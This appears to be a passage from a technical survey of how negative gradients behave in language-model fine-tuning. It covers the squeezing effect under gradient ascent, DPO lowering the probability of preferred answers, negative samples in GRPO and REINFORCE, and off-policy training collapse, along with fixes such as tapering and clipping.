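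Welleck and colleagues also had the model generate continuations and penalised the tokens in any repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 such updates substantially reduced the repetition. Human judges preferred the resulting text to that from the usual fixes, which change how the program picks tokens but not the model's probabilities.

### Where the removed probability goes

When training lowers the probability of one answer, the total probability of the others must rise by the same amount. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that the other answers often do not all share in this gain when the penalised answer was already improbable.

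The picture classifier for cats, chickens and dogs is enough to show the problem. The table lists the probabilities before and after one ascent step of size 1 on the logits. In the last two rows, the dog's logit starts at −5 instead of 0.3.

| | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.208 | 0.689 | 0.103 |
| After ascent on chicken | 0.292 | 0.577 | 0.131 |
| After ascent on dog | 0.153 | 0.822 | 0.025 |
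| Before, with an improbable dog | 0.231 | 0.768 | 0.0006 |
| After ascent on dog | 0.150 | 0.850 | 0.0001 |

Ascent on the chicken, the most likely answer, raises the probability of both other answers. Ascent on the dog raises only the chicken's probability, and by more than the dog loses, because the cat loses probability too. In the last case, the dog's probability was only 0.0006 before the step, yet the step moved 0.08 from the cat to the chicken.

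This happens because an ascent step raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. With the improbable dog, it adds 0.77 to the chicken's logit and 0.23 to the cat's, which widens the gap between them. These changes are large because the step lowers the dog's logit by almost 1, even though the dog was already improbable. An unlikelihood step would lower the dog's logit by 0.0006 and barely change the other two.

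Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a classifier with a softmax output and fixed inputs to its last layer, they prove that the penalised answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the other answers always gains. If all answers start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally. If one answer dominates, all the others tend to fall, and this effect is stronger when the penalised answer is less probable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where a few answers hold most of the probability. To a first approximation, when a training step penalises one of these leading answers, most of the probability it loses goes to the other leading answers.

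A language model makes such a choice at every token, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and usually gives a few tokens much higher probability than the rest. Squeezing is worst under these conditions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning, along with preference training and reinforcement learning, as a setting where negative gradients occur. Squeezing might therefore help explain why models produce repetitive text after too much ascent, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step easily gets stuck in a loop.

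### Preferred answers that become less likely

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which NPO adapts, depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion.

Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models, each on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases absent from the training data. During DPO, almost all of them became less likely, including the preferred answers. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. In one model, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability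 of the preferred answers themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

If squeezing does harm because the rejected answers start out improbable, making them more probable first should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning one model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, and another on the preferred answers only. Before DPO, the first model won 47% of comparisons with the second. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment is better evidence than the probability curves because it changes the supposed cause, although the first model also had twice as much text to learn from.

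Squeezing can't be the whole explanation. When the picture classifier is trained to prefer "cat" to "dog", the side effects of the upward and downward steps on "chicken" cancel exactly, and the probability of "cat" rises. Yet in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer's probability fell sharply in an equally simple setting, with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Training the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely.

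Their explanation is that the logits are not separate parameters. A language model computes them by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token, so moving the internal vector changes every logit at once. An example with one number per word shows how this goes wrong. Let the stored numbers be 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and let each logit be the word's number times an internal value h. The loss wants "No" to gain on "Never", and the only way to do that through h is to lower it. If h falls by 0.5, the logit of "Never" falls by 0.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, so the gap between them improves as intended. The logit of "Yes" meanwhile rises by 0.5. (Training also adjusts the stored numbers, which the example leaves out.)

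For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two answers in a pair. Pairs with a high score contributed most to the fall in the preferred answers' probability. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers. This suggests that gradient difference may also be vulnerable, since its only protection is an ordinary loss on good data.

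### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model itself has written. A program scores each one, for instance by checking the final result of a maths problem, and the score determines the direction of the update. In policy-gradient methods, the simplest of which is REINFORCE, the update for one answer is

θ ← θ − ηA∇L

where L is the cross-entropy loss on the answer and A is its advantage, which measures how much better than average its score is. An answer that scores below average has a negative A, so it receives an ascent step.

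Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, scores a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the right answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The right and wrong answers have equal total weight, so half of the training signal is gradient ascent.

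Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its right answers or only its wrong answers to 7,500 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older method than GRPO. The weighted version of REINFORCE uses both kinds of answer but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1.

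| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched the standard methods when the model had one attempt at each problem. It also kept the model's ability to find rare solutions, which training on right answers reduced. The MATH results are more reliable than the AIME results at 256 attempts, where the differences are small and each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

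Pure ascent usually makes a language model produce gibberish. Zhu and colleagues attribute its success here to the sampling. Training penalises only answers that the model has just written, and the model rarely writes improbable ones. Averaged over many samples, the push on a wrong token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of drawing that token. At a probability of 0.01 this is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ascent on a fixed text. Fresh samples therefore have much the same effect as a saturating loss, because the updates against a mistake stop when the model no longer makes it.

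The removed probability goes to other answers that are already plausible under the model. That helps if good answers are among them, which is likely for a model that is strong in mathematics. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models to test whether the result holds more widely. Training a Qwen2.5 maths model on wrong answers alone improved its reward, but less than training on both right and wrong answers. The reward of a general model, Qwen3-8B-Base, fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. A third model, already fine-tuned on reasoning, got worse when trained on only right or only wrong answers. Ascent is evidently safer with fresh samples, but it can still damage a model.

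Tang and colleagues then varied the relative weight of right and wrong answers on the maths model. Validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had favoured wrong answers much more strongly, giving right answers a weight of 0.1.

Their token-level experiment supports the softmax analysis. Within wrong answers, they strengthened the penalty on either the fifth of tokens to which the model had given the highest probability or the fifth to which it had given the lowest. Penalising the likely tokens made the model's choices more varied, and penalising the unlikely ones made them less varied. Ascent on the chicken and ascent on the dog had the same opposite effects in the picture example. *SPS* (2026) also reports squeezing during GRPO training. The average push on a rare token may be small, but a long answer usually contains a few rare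 tokens, and each one the model writes receives a nearly full-strength push.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the negative gradient in GRPO can leave correct answers barely more likely than before training, or less likely. For models that learn to use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that this effect is worse when wrong answers have a low probability and when they resemble right ones. These two conditions correspond to the explanations of Ren and Sutherland and of Razin and colleagues, respectively, so both mechanisms could operate in the same run.

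Wrong solutions often resemble right ones, since most of their steps may be correct. *ResRL* (2026) therefore reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers when their internal representations resemble those of tokens in right answers. On maths problems, it beat training on wrong answers alone by 9.4% in average accuracy over 16 attempts and by 7.0% in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts.

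### Answers from an older model

The protection from sampling depends on the samples being fresh. Generating long answers is slow, so developers like to reuse them for several updates, or to have some machines generate answers while others train the model. The model then trains on answers from an older version of itself, which is called off-policy training.

Suppose the older version of the model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.2, and training has since reduced it to 0.0001. The answer would appear once in 10,000 fresh samples, but it still makes up a fifth of the stored answers to that question, so the total push against it is 2,000 times as strong. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that the objective then has no upper limit, because making a stored wrong answer less likely always increases it. Training on the stored samples is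 then gradient ascent on a fixed forget set, combined with ordinary training on the right answers.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and 16 stored solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems. Unmodified REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of training most of its output no longer contained a recognisable final answer. Training on only the right answers was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than the proposed method, which uses both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were therefore useful, provided that their effect on training was limited.

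The standard correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio r = p/p_old, where p is the answer's current probability and p_old is its probability under the model that generated it. In the example, r is 0.0005, which cancels the excess exactly. But the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can grow very large. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more likely, r is about 17,000, and that one answer outweighs the rest.

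Le Roux and colleagues keep the correction for wrong answers but cap it at 1. They call this tapering:

weight on a wrong answer = min(r, 1)

weight on a right answer = 1

The first weight, on wrong answers, shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less probable, much like NPO's weight with β = 1. At r = 0.1, this weight is 0.10 and NPO's is 0.18. Right answers keep their full weight, so the model can recover one that has become improbable by accident. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight on wrong answers can fall to zero. The objective has no upper limit if that weight has a positive minimum, however small.

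The method worked best when right answers made up an effective 10 to 20% of the data, whatever their actual share. Other safeguards can hide the benefit of tapering. The version with an uncapped ratio did just as well under the default settings, which limit the size of every gradient. When the researchers loosened that limit and made 60% of the stored answers wrong, the tapered version still improved the model, but the uncapped version raised its share of unusable answers from 12% before training to 31%.

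PPO and GRPO use clipping instead. With the usual setting of 0.2, a wrong answer (or, in GRPO, a wrong token) is not pushed down further once its probability has fallen to 80% of its old value. This keeps repeated training on the same samples from lowering their probability too far, but it also stops learning early. In the experiment with stored solutions, PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside the permitted range. Clipping does not limit the penalty on a wrong answer that has become much more likely since the model wrote it. That penalty grows with the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so *S³-R1* (2026) adds a separate cap.

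Clipping limits how far the model moves before it writes new answers, and the limit resets each time it does. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that clipping isn't enough to keep training stable when the samples are old. They trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters using standard GRPO, which includes clipping, and varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes, so refreshing every 16 updates instead of every 4 cuts it to about a quarter.

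In runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A lower rate may therefore only delay the failure, and a long period of rising reward does not prove that a run is stable.

These experiments varied the age of all samples, so they don't isolate the effect of the negative ones. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) observed a collapse with samples ten updates old and attributes it to a few answers, right or wrong, with very large importance ratios. *BAPO* (2025) attributes more of the problem to negative samples. According to the summary in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), wrong answers dominate the gradient when the clipping limits are fixed, and BAPO adjusts the limits during training to restore the balance.

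The most direct test is an ablation in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026). The paper's method stabilises training by skipping updates on answers to which the model already assigns a very high probability. When it skipped only the correct answers and kept the wrong ones, training still collapsed. Negative updates on likely answers therefore contribute to the collapse, at least when the matching positive updates are removed. This goes against a simple reading of the softmax example, in which ascent on a likely answer was harmless. Tang and colleagues similarly found that extra weight on likely wrong tokens helped early in training but could cause a collapse if kept for too long, so their method gradually removes it.

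*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies NPO itself to reinforcement learning. It is meant for tasks where a checker can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that passes its tests may still have bugs. The method penalises only the answers that fail, using NPO's fading weight. It also scales the penalty according to how many answers in the same group passed the check, since a high count suggests that the removed probability will move to reasonable answers.
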